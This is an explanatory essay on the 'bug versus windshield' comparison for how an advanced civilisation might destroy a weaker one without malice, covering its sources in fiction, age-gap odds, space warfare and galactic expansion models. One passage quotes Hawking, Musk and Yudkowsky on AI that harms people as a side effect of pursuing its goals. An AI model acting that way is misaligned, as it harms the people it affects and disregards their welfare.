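# Bug versus windshield: how an advanced civilisation could destroy a lesser one without malice

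## What the comparison claims and where it comes from

"Bug versus windshield" compares a meeting between two civilisations of very unequal power to a car hitting insects. The driver does not hate the insects, gains nothing by their deaths and would struggle to recall a single one. People who use the comparison mean that an advanced civilisation could destroy a lesser one in much the same way, while busy with something else. The lesser civilisation is usually humanity and the advanced one extraterrestrial, though some of the most similar comparisons come from warnings about artificial intelligence (AI).

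Written out as an argument, the comparison has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Civilisations that meet are far apart in capability.
2. Some advanced civilisations expand, and change what they reach.
3. Their ordinary activity destroys the weaker party unless they take care.
4. They lack a sufficient reason to take care.

Conclusion: a weaker civilisation in the path of such an expansion suffers displacement, though nobody wished it.

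A civilisation is displaced when it loses life, territory, resources or independence to another. Destruction, which is what happens to the bug, is the extreme case.

None of the four premises involves hatred. They are consistent with some civilisations being cruel, but the conclusion doesn't depend on cruelty.

Under the first premise, the weaker side is helpless. A near equal could fight back or bargain, which would give the stronger side a selfish reason to be careful. The second premise brings the two together, and it requires only one expanding civilisation. A reader commenting on *The Enigma of Contact* (2010), a post on the interstellar flight blog Centauri Dreams, wrote that "all it takes is one faction of one society" to start colonising. The novelist Crawford Kilian argues in *The Alien Invaders Are Always Us* (2025) that an advanced civilisation would probably foresee the trouble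 that comes with conquest and settlement, drop the idea and live within limits of its own choosing. That may well be true of most advanced civilisations, but the premise is only about some of them.

The third premise is that harm happens by default and avoiding it takes effort. Another reader of the same blog wrote that even peaceful aliens might kill everyone as "an unintended side effect of some routine activity of theirs".

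The word "sufficient" matters in the fourth premise because drivers do have reasons to spare insects. A smeared windshield is a nuisance, and many drivers would say, if asked, that they'd rather not kill anything, but they drive anyway. So the premise allows for a civilisation that has some sympathy, but too little to change its plans.

The conclusion also holds only if an expanding civilisation is near enough to matter. The argument doesn't establish whether one is, or how many exist.

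### Four attitudes

A stronger civilisation could do the same damage with very different attitudes towards its victim, and it is easy to run these together.

Malice is wanting another's harm for its own sake, as the stock invaders of horror comics do. In *When Earthman and Alien Meet*, a 1968 magazine article, the science-fiction author Arthur C. Clarke rated insanely malevolent invaders the least plausible kind, since they would have destroyed themselves long before they reached Earth. This reasoning is a bit hasty, because a species might keep the peace at home and be murderous abroad, as human empires have sometimes done. But even if Clarke was right, he ruled out only malicious invaders, and the windshield argument doesn't depend on malice.

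Strategic hostility means deliberately harming another civilisation, without hatred, because it looks like a threat or a rival. A reader of Centauri Dreams summarised the version in *The Killing Star*, a 1995 novel by Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski, as three rules. Every species puts its own survival ahead of any other's. Any species that has come to dominate its home planet is alert, aggressive and, when necessary, ruthless. Every species will assume that the first two rules apply to the others. On this view, the safe course is to kill any intelligent neighbour as soon as it is detected. The "dark forest" of Liu Cixin's novels, a galaxy where civilisations hide and shoot, rests on similar fears. A second reader objected that the same rules describe countries on Earth, which do not all try to exterminate one another. Either way, a civilisation that strikes first out of fear takes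 its victim seriously as a threat, unlike a driver who hits a bug.

Indifference is knowing that another exists and giving its welfare no weight. In Scientific American's *Why Do We Assume Extraterrestrials Might Want to Visit Us?*, the astronomer Avi Loeb notes that people on a sidewalk know there are ants around but rarely stop to examine them, and suggests that an older species may have as little interest in humanity. Loeb was explaining why nobody has visited, so the lack of interest sounds harmless there, but a pedestrian who pays no attention to ants can also step on them.

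Non-recognition is failing to notice another being, or failing to see that it is intelligent or that it matters. Clarke retells an example from Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men*, a 1930 novel about the human future. Stapledon's Martians are microscopic and form a thinking being only when they gather into a cloud. Holding themselves together as a solid exhausts them, so they worship hard, rigid things. On Earth they notice cars and collect diamonds, but ignore the soft, half-liquid people who carry the diamonds.

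The researchers Szocik and Abylkasymova have considered the possibility outside fiction. According to Inverse, they see no reason why a spacefaring alien species should share human logic, motives or emotions, and they imagine a first contact in which the visitors never realise they have found intelligent life.

The weaker civilisation may also fail to recognise the stronger one, just as a bug presumably doesn't know what a car is. Centauri Dreams illustrates this with magnetic monopoles, particles with a single magnetic pole that many physicists expect to exist but nobody has found. The physicist Paul Davies once toyed with the idea that somebody had already removed them. He did not propose this seriously, and warned that a mistaken theory may be a far more likely explanation than an alien supercivilisation. Still, the idea illustrates how a weaker civilisation might live in the aftermath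 of an encounter without knowing it had happened.

These distinctions affect what could happen when a civilisation announces that it exists and can think. The message might save it from a listener that had failed to recognise it, but could be fatal if the listener is strategically hostile. An indifferent listener would learn nothing new from it. Only indifference and non-recognition belong to the windshield argument. The driver shows some of each, being indifferent to insects in general and failing to see the one that hits the glass.

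### The phrase

The words come from a folk saying about luck. Knopfler's *The Bug*, which the British band Dire Straits released in 1991, has the refrain "Sometimes you're the windshield / Sometimes you're the bug", followed by a second pair from baseball, the Louisville Slugger and the ball. The song made the saying popular, and a cover by the American singer Mary Chapin Carpenter spread it further. In *Modern Proverbs appeal*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Mullins (2007) recalls hearing it first from Carpenter.

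It is less clear whether the songwriter, Mark Knopfler, coined the windshield saying. In *Sometimes you eat the bear*, Horn (2004) quotes a correspondent on the same list who compared it with an older saying about eating the bear. The subject line of their exchange dates the older saying to 1904. The correspondent thought the windshield version was much later but gave no date.

In the song, the roles can switch, so a listener who is the bug today can hope to be the windshield tomorrow. The comparison between civilisations keeps the roles fixed, because it assumes a gap in technology too large to reverse quickly.

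It is unknown who first applied the phrase to civilisations. It does not come from the roboticist Rodney Brooks's essay *A Fair Fight?*, which mentions neither a bug nor a windshield, though the essay might seem a likely source because it asks whether humans and aliens could ever be evenly matched. It ends with a lion and an American dentist, but the dentist presumably went to Africa to hunt the lion, whereas a windshield hits a bug by accident.

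The comparison has no known original text, so nobody can settle a dispute about its meaning by checking what its author intended. Related comparisons have clearer origins.

### Ants, bacteria and bypasses

The oldest of the famous ones is also among the least like a windshield. Wells, in *The War of the Worlds* (1898), has Martians watching the Earth "with envious eyes" from a planet that is cooling and losing its oceans. They have studied humanity as closely as a man with a microscope studies the creatures in a drop of water, so they can hardly have failed to notice it. They want the planet, and invasion is their only escape. The narrator asks readers not to judge them too harshly, given what Europeans did to the people of Tasmania. (Wells wrote as if no Tasmanians survived. Some did, and their descendants live there today.)

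Ants come in later, when the narrator meets an artilleryman on Putney Hill. The artilleryman argues that this was never a war, any more than there is war between men and ants. Ants build their cities and have their revolutions "until the men want them out of the way". But humans are "eatable ants", because the Martians feed on people. He thinks the Martians are too busy building their machines to bother with humans for now, and have attacked mainly because humans keep harassing them with guns. He therefore plans to live in the drains under London and pass for harmless vermin. The best the weaker side can hope for here is indifference. The plan comes to nothing, mostly because he would rather drink champagne and play cards than dig.

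The only part of the invasion that resembles a bug hitting a windshield is the spread of a red weed from Mars. The weed grows along the Thames and chokes it, and the river floods the valley, though the Martians have no need for the flood.

By 1968 the ant comparison was also being used to reassure. Playboy (1968) interviewed the film director Stanley Kubrick about *2001: A Space Odyssey* and asked why he expected aliens to be benevolent. "Why should a vastly superior race bother to harm or destroy us?" Kubrick replied. If an ant wrote in the sand at his feet that it was sentient and wanted to talk, he doubted that he would rush to grind it under his heel. He also couldn't think of anything on Earth worth travelling between stars to steal, including gold, oil and coal. He did allow for "psychotic civilizations", and he quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson's warning that intelligence may turn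 out to be a cancer of technological exploitation spreading across a galaxy. But his reassurance assumes that harm needs a motive, and drivers kill midges without one.

Robert Freitas raised a different objection in *Xenology* (1979), a book-length study of extraterrestrial life. The book sets Kubrick's ant beside a remark by the physicist Philip Morrison, which it reports second-hand. Morrison said that if bacteria arranged themselves under the microscope to spell out a request not to put iodine on the plate, his first inclination would not be to sterilise them. Freitas answers that no ant or bacterium is likely to learn English. A clever ant might do better to bite Kubrick's leg three times, then once, then four times, once and five times, to show that it knows the digits of pi, and Kubrick might well swat it without a thought. Bacteria trying to signal would look like an infection. The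 book also quotes the writer John Macvey, who asked who notices "the single 'friendly' ant" when spreading pesticide.

Freitas makes the stronger argument, because Kubrick and Morrison both start with a creature that has already made itself understood, and the whole difficulty is in making oneself understood.

Clarke preferred to compare humanity to bees. Bees in a hive know nothing of their keeper, and people leave bees and wasps alone unless they have a good reason not to. Clarke added that humanity, with its hundred-megaton bombs, is not entirely without a sting, which casts doubt on the first premise. The comparison is more reassuring than it should be, because beekeepers do disturb their hives, generally to take honey.

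Douglas Adams turned the idea into a joke about planning permission. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a fleet of Vogons, an officious alien species, arrives above the Earth and announces over a loudspeaker that the planet stands in the way of a "hyperspatial express route". The announcement, as quoted by LitCharts, includes the word "regrettably". Time, describing the 1979 book, used the more familiar name, a hyperspace bypass. The demolition was part of the story from the start. Adams recalls in an introduction to the book that he invented Ford Prefect because he needed a character from another planet to explain to the audience what was going on. The Vogons know that the Earth has inhabitants and address them directly, but don't regard their presence as an objection to the demolition.

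The bluntest version of the comparison is in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* (2008). The Trisolarans, whose invasion fleet is still centuries away, send humanity the message "You're bugs." A policeman then drives two despairing scientists out to see a swarm of locusts in the fields. He points out that the gap between people and locusts is wider than the one between Trisolarans and people, yet locusts have survived everything people have done to fight them. His otherwise good speech overlooks that locusts survive as a species because there are so many of them in so many places. A civilisation confined to one planet is closer to a single insect. The Trisolarans also talk as if they were indifferent to humans when they are strategically hostile. By the time they send the message, they have gone to great lengths to sabotage human physics because they fear what humans might invent before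 the fleet arrives.

In 2010, as Centauri Dreams reported, the physicist Stephen Hawking imagined aliens as nomads in massive ships who had used up their home planet, and compared their arrival with Columbus's. Five years later he described harm through indifference rather than conquest, when a teacher asked him on Reddit how to talk to students about "evil AI". Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, reprints the reply: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." Hawking asked the teacher to imagine being in charge of a hydroelectric project that will flood a valley with an anthill in it. The person in charge doesn't hate ants and has a decent aim, producing green energy, but the result is still "too bad for the ants".

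In the 2018 documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, Elon Musk replaced the dam with a road, saying that people who build a road through an anthill have nothing against ants. Eliezer Yudkowsky's often-repeated line about an AI that has other uses for a person's atoms makes a similar point.

### How the images differ

Set side by side, these images do not describe the same event.

| Image | How the harm comes about | What the stronger party gains from it | Attitude |
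|---|---|---|---|
| Bug on a windshield | Collision with something passing through | Nothing | Indifference and non-recognition |
| Anthill under a road or dam, Earth under a bypass | Another use for the same ground | The ground | Indifference |
| "Friendly" ant in the pesticide | Treatment of a whole population | Relief from a nuisance | Non-recognition |
| Ant under a boot | A deliberate step | Satisfaction, or safety | Malice or strategic hostility |
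| Wells's Martians | Invasion | A planet, and food | Envy and need, with strategic hostility towards anyone armed |

People most often treat the windshield and the dam as interchangeable comparisons, but the difference between them matters as soon as somebody raises an objection. The bug's death is a side effect, meaning harm that an activity causes but doesn't need in order to achieve its aim. The driver would arrive just as well without hitting the bug. The anthill is a case of resource taking, where the harm happens because something the victim lives on is useful for another's aim. The engineer needs the valley where the ants live, although their deaths serve no purpose.

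Kubrick and Clarke both replied that Earth has nothing worth the trip. If that is right, it counts heavily against the dam comparison, but it has no force against the windshield comparison, because a car takes nothing from the bug. Kilian's remark that nobody wants to colonise an anthill fails in a similar way, because road builders want only the ground under it.

Space is so large, however, that two small things crossing it will hardly ever collide. That distance protects the bug, but it protects the ants much less if the builders mean to use every valley they come to.

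## Why civilisations that meet would seldom be equals

The first premise, that civilisations which meet would differ greatly in capability, rests mainly on timing. Stars and their planets differ in age by billions of years, while technology can change beyond recognition in a few centuries. Two civilisations that developed independently would therefore almost never be at the same stage when one reached the other.

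Astronomers have good evidence that Earth-like planets vary widely in age. Lineweaver (2001) calculated in *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe* that the average Earth-like planet around a Sun-like star is 1.8 billion years older than Earth, give or take 0.9 billion, and that about three quarters of such planets are older than Earth. The oldest are about 6.4 billion years older, according to *Cosmological Constraints on Terrestrial Planet Formation*. *KOI-3158* (2015) describes a real example, a star about 11.2 billion years old with Earth-sized planets that were already older when Earth formed than Earth is now.

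However, the average rocky planet in the observable universe is almost 3 billion years younger than Earth, according to *Terrestrial planets across space and time* (2016). The average age is so low because it counts distant planets as they were when the light now reaching us left them. This is the right age to use for visitors from distant galaxies, who must have left at least as long ago as that light. Within the Milky Way, light's travel time hardly affects the average, because light crosses the galaxy in about 100,000 years.

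### The odds of a near match

Suppose that two civilisations start at independent dates, each equally likely to fall anywhere in a span of 5 billion years. If T is the span and d is the largest gap that still counts as a near match, the chance of a near match is

2d/T − (d/T)²

The 2 is there because either civilisation could be the earlier one, and the last term is too small to matter here. The chance that the two start within 1,000 years of each other is about 1 in 2.5 million, and the chance that they start within a million years is about 1 in 2,500. A thousand-year match is about as likely as two strangers being born within eight minutes of each other, if their births could fall anywhere in an eighty-year range.

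Humanity's odds are slightly different because it has only just started. Any given existing civilisation has about a 1 in 5 million chance of having started in the last thousand years. Even if the galaxy held 100,000 of them, the chance that at least one had started that recently would be only about 1 in 50.

Norris, in *How Old is ET?*, made a similar calculation for the search for alien signals. It assumes that a civilisation takes about 5 billion years to appear after its star forms, and then lasts as long as the star does. A civilisation that the search found would typically be 1.7 billion years ahead of humanity, with less than one chance in a thousand that its lead was under a million years. (A steady rate of starts over 5 billion years would put the median at 2.5 billion, so the 1.7 looks like a slip, but nothing here turns on it.)

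Start dates may not be spread uniformly, because something could have synchronised them. Norris considers gamma-ray bursts, brief and enormously energetic explosions. By conventional estimates, one should go off near the centre of the Milky Way every 200 million years or so and kill almost everything on Earth outside the deep ocean. If a burst had sterilised the whole galaxy 200 million years ago, every existing civilisation would have started since then, but the chance of a thousand-year match would rise to only about 1 in 100,000. For even odds, all the start dates would have to fall within the same 3,400 years or so. Norris also points out that life on Earth has lasted at least 4 billion years. Either the estimates are wrong, or Earth has been so lucky that there is probably nobody else to meet.

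The calculation also doesn't account for civilisations dying out. If technological civilisations usually destroyed themselves within a few centuries, any two that existed at once would be close in age and the premise would fail, but two would hardly ever exist at once. In *How Common Are Biological ETIs in the Galaxy*, Scherf and Lammer (2025) suggest that the nearest technological species could be 33,000 light years away, and that it would have to be at least 280,000 years old to exist at the same time as humans.

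The civilisations that anyone finds are therefore likely to be older ones. *Contact Inequality* (Kipping, Frank and Scharf, 2020) assumes that civilisations' lifetimes, L, follow an exponential distribution, (1/τ)e^(−L/τ), with average τ. Short lifetimes are the most common, but a civilisation that lasts ten times as long is ten times as likely to exist at any given time, so the chance of finding one is proportional to L. Weighting the distribution by L doubles the average lifetime of the civilisations that are found, to 2τ, and doubles their average age too. Similarly, in an old forest, trees that live over a thousand years might be 1% of all the trees that ever grow but 10% of those standing.

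In this model, first contact is more likely than not to be with an older civilisation, provided that average lifetimes could exceed about 2.7 times humanity's current technological age, which is a low threshold. The result would reverse if civilisations became much harder to detect as they aged, though one that was spreading might still reach humans however well it hid. Kipping and colleagues add that an older civilisation need not be more advanced, although they consider that the obvious expectation.

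### How much the gap matters

Brooks reaches a similar conclusion from the history of weapons. Humans have had guns for about 400 years and, if science fiction is any guide, will have blasters in another 200. For the evenly matched battles of films and television, aliens would have to arrive near that 600-year window in a universe 13.8 billion years old, which gives odds of about 1 in 23 million. This slightly overstates how unlikely such a match is, since no civilisation could have existed for the first few billion years, but cutting the span to 5 billion years only improves the odds to about 1 in 8 million.

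A very large gap may also rule out the friendliest outcome, in which the stronger side brings the weaker one up to its own level. Gato-Rivera, in *Brane Worlds, the Subanthropic Principle and the Undetectability Conjecture*, argues that peaceful colonisers would try this only with a civilisation that wasn't far behind. Otherwise they would treat it as a protected species and mostly leave it alone, as people do with mountain gorillas in a reserve. People don't make official contact with the dominant males, and they couldn't teach even the cleverest gorilla the equations of electromagnetism. Gato-Rivera expects typical civilisations to be at least hundreds of thousands of years ahead of ours, with far more capable brains, so teaching wouldn't be enough to close the gap. Aggressive colonisers would exploit or annihilate the weaker side as far as it suited them.

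That is partly a guess, because humans have writing and mathematics to build on and gorillas don't, so humans might get further with a patient teacher than the comparison suggests. But a wider gap would presumably require more patience, and an indifferent civilisation would have little reason to make the effort.

Even a civilisation that stayed far away might do some damage. Clarke thought that people who picked up alien broadcasts would probably rise to the challenge if the gap between the two civilisations looked bridgeable. But if they felt like Neanderthals looking at New York City, he thought the shock might make them give up.

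### If technology levels off

All of this assumes that older civilisations are stronger, which is true only while technology keeps improving. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, argues that technology stops improving fairly early. If so, and if civilisations typically last much longer than humans have had advanced technology, nearly all of them have already reached that plateau. A million-year-old civilisation would then be no weaker than a billion-year-old one.

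Corbet puts the plateau above present-day Earth but well short of the ability to build Dyson spheres, vast arrays of collectors that capture all the energy of a star. Civilisations at this level would make no further leap as large as the discovery of electricity, and they would find one another rather dull. In Corbet's rough model, they lose interest in exploring after meeting a hundred or so others like themselves.

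Physics sets limits, so it is hard to dispute that technology levels off somewhere, but much less certain that it levels off so low. Corbet's evidence includes a finding that scientific papers and patents have become less disruptive, signs that progress in computer chips is slowing, and a fall in American energy use per person since 1979. A few decades of one species' history are very little evidence of where the limits are, and energy use per person can fall simply because houses are better insulated.

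The higher the plateau, the further humanity is below it. A civilisation that used the whole output of a star would have several trillion times as much power as humanity uses now. If Corbet is right about the height, humanity is already most of the way up and has little to fear from the gap. But the gap is wide enough for the windshield comparison to hold if the plateau is near the limits of known physics.

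Either way, age stops mattering once a civilisation reaches technological maturity, the stage at which it is close to those limits. If maturity takes 10,000 years and civilisations last a billion years, for example, each is young, meaning not yet mature, for only one part in 100,000 of its life, and most meetings are between mature equals. The first premise is therefore probably false of civilisations in general, but it remains true of nearly every meeting that involves a young civilisation such as humanity.

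### A gap small enough to close

Two young civilisations would very rarely meet. Under the formula, the chance that they start within a century of each other is about 1 in 25 million. They would also travel slowly. At the speed of New Horizons, the probe that flew past Pluto, a trip to the nearest star would take about 100,000 years. Explorers who set out for a young civilisation would probably find that it had advanced or disappeared by the time they arrived.

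The retired American diplomat Michael Michaud nevertheless thinks a small gap is worth considering, and illustrates with a human example what a lead of about a century might mean. In July 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships to the entrance of Edo Bay, near what is now Tokyo, with orders to force Japan to open its ports to trade. Japanese fishermen watched the steamships move against the wind with their sails furled. The defenders had stretched screens in front of some forts, perhaps to suggest hidden guns, but the Americans could see through a telescope that some of the forts were unfinished.

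Perry told the Japanese that he would destroy them if they chose to fight, and had his squadron's 73 cannons fire blanks. He returned the following February with ten ships and 1,600 men, and after a month of negotiations he had a treaty without fighting a battle.

Japan lost control over who could enter its ports, a mild form of displacement. But Perry wanted Japan's agreement, so he had to notice the Japanese and, up to a point, respect them. The gap also closed quickly. Readers of Michaud's essay noted that Japan modernised fast enough to defeat Russia in the war of 1904–05, about fifty years after Perry arrived.

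Other readers mentioned that Japan had advantages that a young civilisation might not have against aliens. It had been in contact with Europe since the 1500s and kept track of Western military developments. The Dutch had warned that Perry was coming, and the two sides could talk to each other in Dutch.

Michaud also mentions a theory that humanity is most likely to encounter near-equals, because the most advanced civilisations would ignore humanity. The theory may be right about which civilisations would talk to humans, but the windshield argument is about civilisations that do harm while ignoring their victims.

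### Why a mature defender is hard to dislodge

When mature civilisations meet, the older one need not have the upper hand. Millidge (2025), an AI researcher who warns that he is not a physicist, imagines a war between neighbouring galaxies, each controlled by a civilisation at the limits of technology. He concludes that a well-prepared defender has a strong advantage.

The attacker's main problem is distance. Light takes about 2.5 million years to travel between Andromeda and the Milky Way, so an attacker in Andromeda would see its targets here as they were that long ago, and its beams would take as long again to reach them. A planet on a predictable orbit would still be easy to hit, but a habitat that changed course at random could be almost anywhere by then.

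Projectiles with their own sensors could follow a moving target. However, they take a great deal of energy to launch, and the defender needs only a slight push from a laser to make them miss. Space is so empty that they are then unlikely to hit anything else. An invasion fleet would also have to slow down, which means carrying fuel for braking and pointing its exhaust at the defender, giving away its approach. If it arrived at all, it would face a defender with all its industry close at hand.

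Being older doesn't solve these problems for an attacker, because age brings no better weapons once both sides have reached the limit. An older attacker might hold more territory and so have more energy to use, but Millidge still expects it to lose more than it could gain from a war between two such galaxies. A mature civilisation that only wanted resources would do better to leave its mature neighbour alone.

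The case is weaker for a defender with only one star. Between neighbouring stars, the delays shrink to years or centuries, and Millidge gives the defender only a small advantage. But a commenter on *Hidden universal expansion*, an online post about aliens that conceal their growth, judged a star system with a swarm of collectors and advanced AI to be "unassailable on short timescales" and impossible to invade at a profit.

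The reader and Millidge were considering different attacks. The reader was thinking of small probes trying to settle in the system, where the defender could use a star's energy against machines that had brought very little of their own. Millidge was thinking of bombardment from a nearby system with beams and fast projectiles. Neither a star nor anything built close around it can dodge a beam. A defender with one star may therefore be easy to wreck from a distance but still very hard to replace, which helps against an attacker that wants its resources but not against one that only wants to destroy it.

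A young civilisation has neither kind of protection. The same reader expected that a small probe from a mature civilisation would defeat a primitive one, but could not even cause trouble for one that was almost mature. In *War in space*, a talk based on Millidge's essay, Wiblin notes that the defender's advantage belongs to civilisations that are mature, spread out and prepared. Humanity is "emphatically not that", living on a single planet whose orbit is predictable for billions of years.

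Only a meeting between a mature civilisation and a young one resembles a bug hitting a windshield, because the mature one could destroy the young one without changing its plans. Two mature civilisations could hurt each other too badly for either to miss the collision, and two young ones would have to bargain or fight.

The young civilisation might not stay helpless for long, though. The reader suggested that if it saw the other coming, it would rush to reach the almost mature stage, where a probe could no longer do it much harm. Whether it got there in time would depend on how much earlier the first light from the expansion arrived than the probes did.

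## How an expanding civilisation reaches others, and with how much warning

How much warning a young civilisation gets depends on how far away an expansion starts and how fast its front travels. The front is the outer edge of the region that the expanding civilisation has reached and begun to change. Nobody has seen one, so the second premise rests on models. The earliest models came from people trying to show that there are no aliens.

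### Filling one galaxy

Michael Hart argued in 1975 that if intelligent beings lived elsewhere in the Milky Way, some would have reached Earth by now, and that their absence shows they do not exist. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), Hart calculated that a civilisation whose ships moved at a tenth of the speed of light could spread through the galaxy in 650,000 to 2 million years. Even the longer figure is only 1/5,000 of the galaxy's age of about 10 billion years.

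In 1980 Frank Tipler proposed that a civilisation could expand using machines instead of settlers. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016) points out that Hart had mentioned robots in only one sentence. Tipler imagined a probe with roughly human intelligence that would build copies of itself from local material and send them on to other stars. Such machines are usually called von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann. The builders would need to make only the first one. If every probe made two copies, 38 rounds of copying would produce one for each of the Milky Way's 250 billion or so stars. Tipler concluded that humans are probably the only intelligent species in the universe.

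Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that real expansion would be more like slow diffusion. They also suggested that travellers might have deliberately bypassed the solar system because intelligence was evolving here. Geoffrey Landis proposed in 1998 that some settlements would found others and some would not, which could leave large regions empty, perhaps including ours. Kipping (2026) recounts these replies in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* and suggests that such gaps matter less for machines. Unlike settlers, who look for pleasant worlds, a self-copying machine could presumably use almost any rock.

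The absence of aliens on Earth supports Hart and Tipler's argument only if expansion is close to inevitable. The windshield argument requires only one civilisation to expand from near enough to reach us, so unsettled regions in the galaxy offer little reassurance.

### Crossing between galaxies

An expanding civilisation need not stop at the edge of its galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that travel between galaxies differs from travel between stars mainly in taking longer, and that a probe that can lie dormant on the shorter trip can probably do so on the longer one. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does, and to automate anything they can do. Since an acorn weighing about a gram can grow into a tree that makes more acorns, they suppose that a 30-gram replicator, including its AI and manipulator arms, could land on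 an asteroid and build whatever it needed.

Stopping is the difficult part. A fixed launcher at home can accelerate the probe, but the probe has to carry its own fuel for braking. The relativistic rocket equation gives the change of speed, Δv, that a rocket can manage:

Δv = c · tanh[(w/c) · ln(m₀/m₁)]

Here w is the effective speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass before braking and m₁ is the mass that arrives. Because of the logarithm, a modest increase in speed can require an enormous increase in fuel. Braking from 0.99c with fission, for example, would take a rocket more massive than Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg choose a 35-tonne probe for nuclear fission at 0.5c, 15 tonnes for fusion at 0.8c and 5 kilograms for antimatter at 0.99c.

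"Eternity in Six Hours" (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough energy to start colonising the whole reachable universe. By the same reasoning, civilisations in millions of other galaxies could have reached the Milky Way by now.

The 30-gram mass is a guess. Armstrong and Sandberg give an upper bound of 500 tonnes, about 17 million times heavier, from a design that Robert Freitas published in 1980. If the energy needed rises in proportion, six hours of sunlight becomes roughly 11,000 years, which is still short compared with the journey. Their argument therefore holds even if the mass is wrong by a very large factor, but it would fail if self-copying machines turned out not to work over such distances. One reader of Centauri Dreams objected that nobody knows whether a real device could withstand the trip and go on making good copies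 of copies.

### Bubbles in space

Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, asked how much of the universe such expansions would have taken by now. Olson used the mathematics of phase transitions, in which bubbles of a new phase appear at random places and grow until they run into one another. In Olson's model, the bubbles are civilisations that appear at random wherever Earth-like planets are old enough, spread in all directions at a steady speed and take whatever matter they can use.

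The share of space that remains untouched at time t is

g(t) = exp[−∫ f(t′) V(t′,t) dt′]

where f is the rate at which expansions start and V is the volume that one starting at t′ has filled by t. The integral is the average number of expansions that would have covered any given place by now. If that average is one, about 37% of space is still untouched.

In Olson's default scenario, fronts travel at 0.5c and one new expansion starts every billion years in each cube of space 4.6 billion light years across. About 88% of the universe would already be full. Olson chose these numbers for convenience and does not present them as likely.

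The later paper *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (Olson, 2018) tried to estimate how often such expansions begin, using humanity's date of arrival. If expansions had been common, they would have left few empty galaxies for a species like ours to appear in. Olson worked through 81 scenarios, with expansion speeds from 0.1c to 0.9c and humanity arriving at an average date or somewhat late. A typical rate was about one expansion per billion years in a sphere 5 billion light years in radius, which holds perhaps a hundred million large galaxies.

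### Grabby civilisations

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors begin with a puzzle about that same date. They suppose that life must pass through several "hard steps", each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the planet lasts. With n such steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. If n is 6, their middle estimate, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance.

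Most stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting about two thousand times as long, so nearly all civilisations should appear in the distant future, and humanity looks strangely early. By this calculation, more than 99% of advanced life should arise later than today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

Hanson calls a civilisation "grabby" if it expands fast, visibly changes the space it occupies and prevents others from arising there. Hanson and colleagues argue that if grabby civilisations are going to take all the space fairly soon, any civilisation that finds itself in empty space must have appeared early.

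The model has three parameters. Hanson and colleagues take the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth. They estimate how often new grabby civilisations appear by treating today as a typical date for one to start, which assumes that humanity has at least some chance of starting one. They infer their expansion speed from the fact that we see no grabby civilisations in the sky.

On their estimates, grabby civilisations already hold 40–50% of the universe, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Humanity's descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, assuming both civilisations expand and meet partway. If humanity stayed at home, the other civilisation would have to cover the whole distance, which would take at least twice as long.

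### A model with fewer assumptions

Kipping objects that these models make too many assumptions, each of which critics can attack, and proposes one with only three parameters: how often a galaxy launches an "infection", how fast the infection travels, and when the first one could have started. An infection here is anything that spreads by itself and leaves no observers like us in the places it transforms.

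The calculation is short for a universe that stands still. Let n be the number of galaxies per unit of volume (no longer the number of hard steps), λ the rate at which each launches infections, and u their speed. An infection that started a time s ago has spread to a distance us. Any given galaxy therefore has (4/3)πu³s³n others near enough to have infected it from that date. Multiplying by λ and adding up all the dates since the process began, a time T ago, gives the average number of fronts that should have arrived:

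N = (π/3) n λ u³ T⁴

As in Olson's model, the untouched share is e^(−N), so the universe is half full when N reaches about 0.69. (A galaxy can also infect itself, but that hardly affects the total.)

Kipping does the full calculation for an expanding universe. The most cautious version has fronts moving at 0.1c and no launches until 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, which allows 2.8 billion years for the oldest known rocky planets to form and 4.5 billion for evolution at Earth's pace. In that version, half the universe is filled today if 1 galaxy in 240,000 has ever launched an expansion. If launches could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, 1 galaxy in a million is enough. With that earlier start and fronts close to the speed of light, 1 galaxy in a billion is enough, or about one star in 100 quintillion. This is because the formula contains u³, so fronts that are ten times as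 fast fill the same space with a thousandth as many launches.

The chance of being in an untouched galaxy falls from one in two to one in a thousand if N rises only tenfold, from 0.69 to 6.9.

These figures are thresholds, and the true launch rate could be zero, but they show how few launches the second premise requires. At speeds near that of light, half the universe would be occupied even if only one galaxy in a billion ever launched an expansion.

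Kipping also criticises the grabby model for depending on hard steps. Daniel Mills and colleagues challenged the idea of hard steps in 2025, arguing that intelligence may have had to wait for Earth's environment to become suitable rather than for a series of lucky accidents. Hanson and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. The Tⁿ law still holds if the history of life also includes easy steps, long delays and steps that get only one try. But if there were hardly any hard steps, humanity would no longer look so early, and the estimate of 200 million to 2 billion years would lose much of its support. The simpler claim that very rare launches could fill the universe would still stand, because Kipping derives it without any hard steps.

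### The warning time

Light from an expansion always arrives before the expansion does. If it starts at a distance D and its front moves at speed v, the first light takes D/c to arrive and the front takes D/v. The warning time is the difference:

W = D(1/v − 1/c)

This ignores the expansion of the universe, which matters little over a hundred million light years.

| Where the expansion starts | Warning at 0.5c | Warning at 0.9c | Warning at 0.99c |
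|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 light years away, in the Milky Way | 50,000 years | 5,600 years | 500 years |
| 2.5 million light years away, in Andromeda | 2.5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |
| 100 million light years away | 100 million years | 11 million years | 1 million years |
| 800 million light years away | 800 million years | 89 million years | 8 million years |

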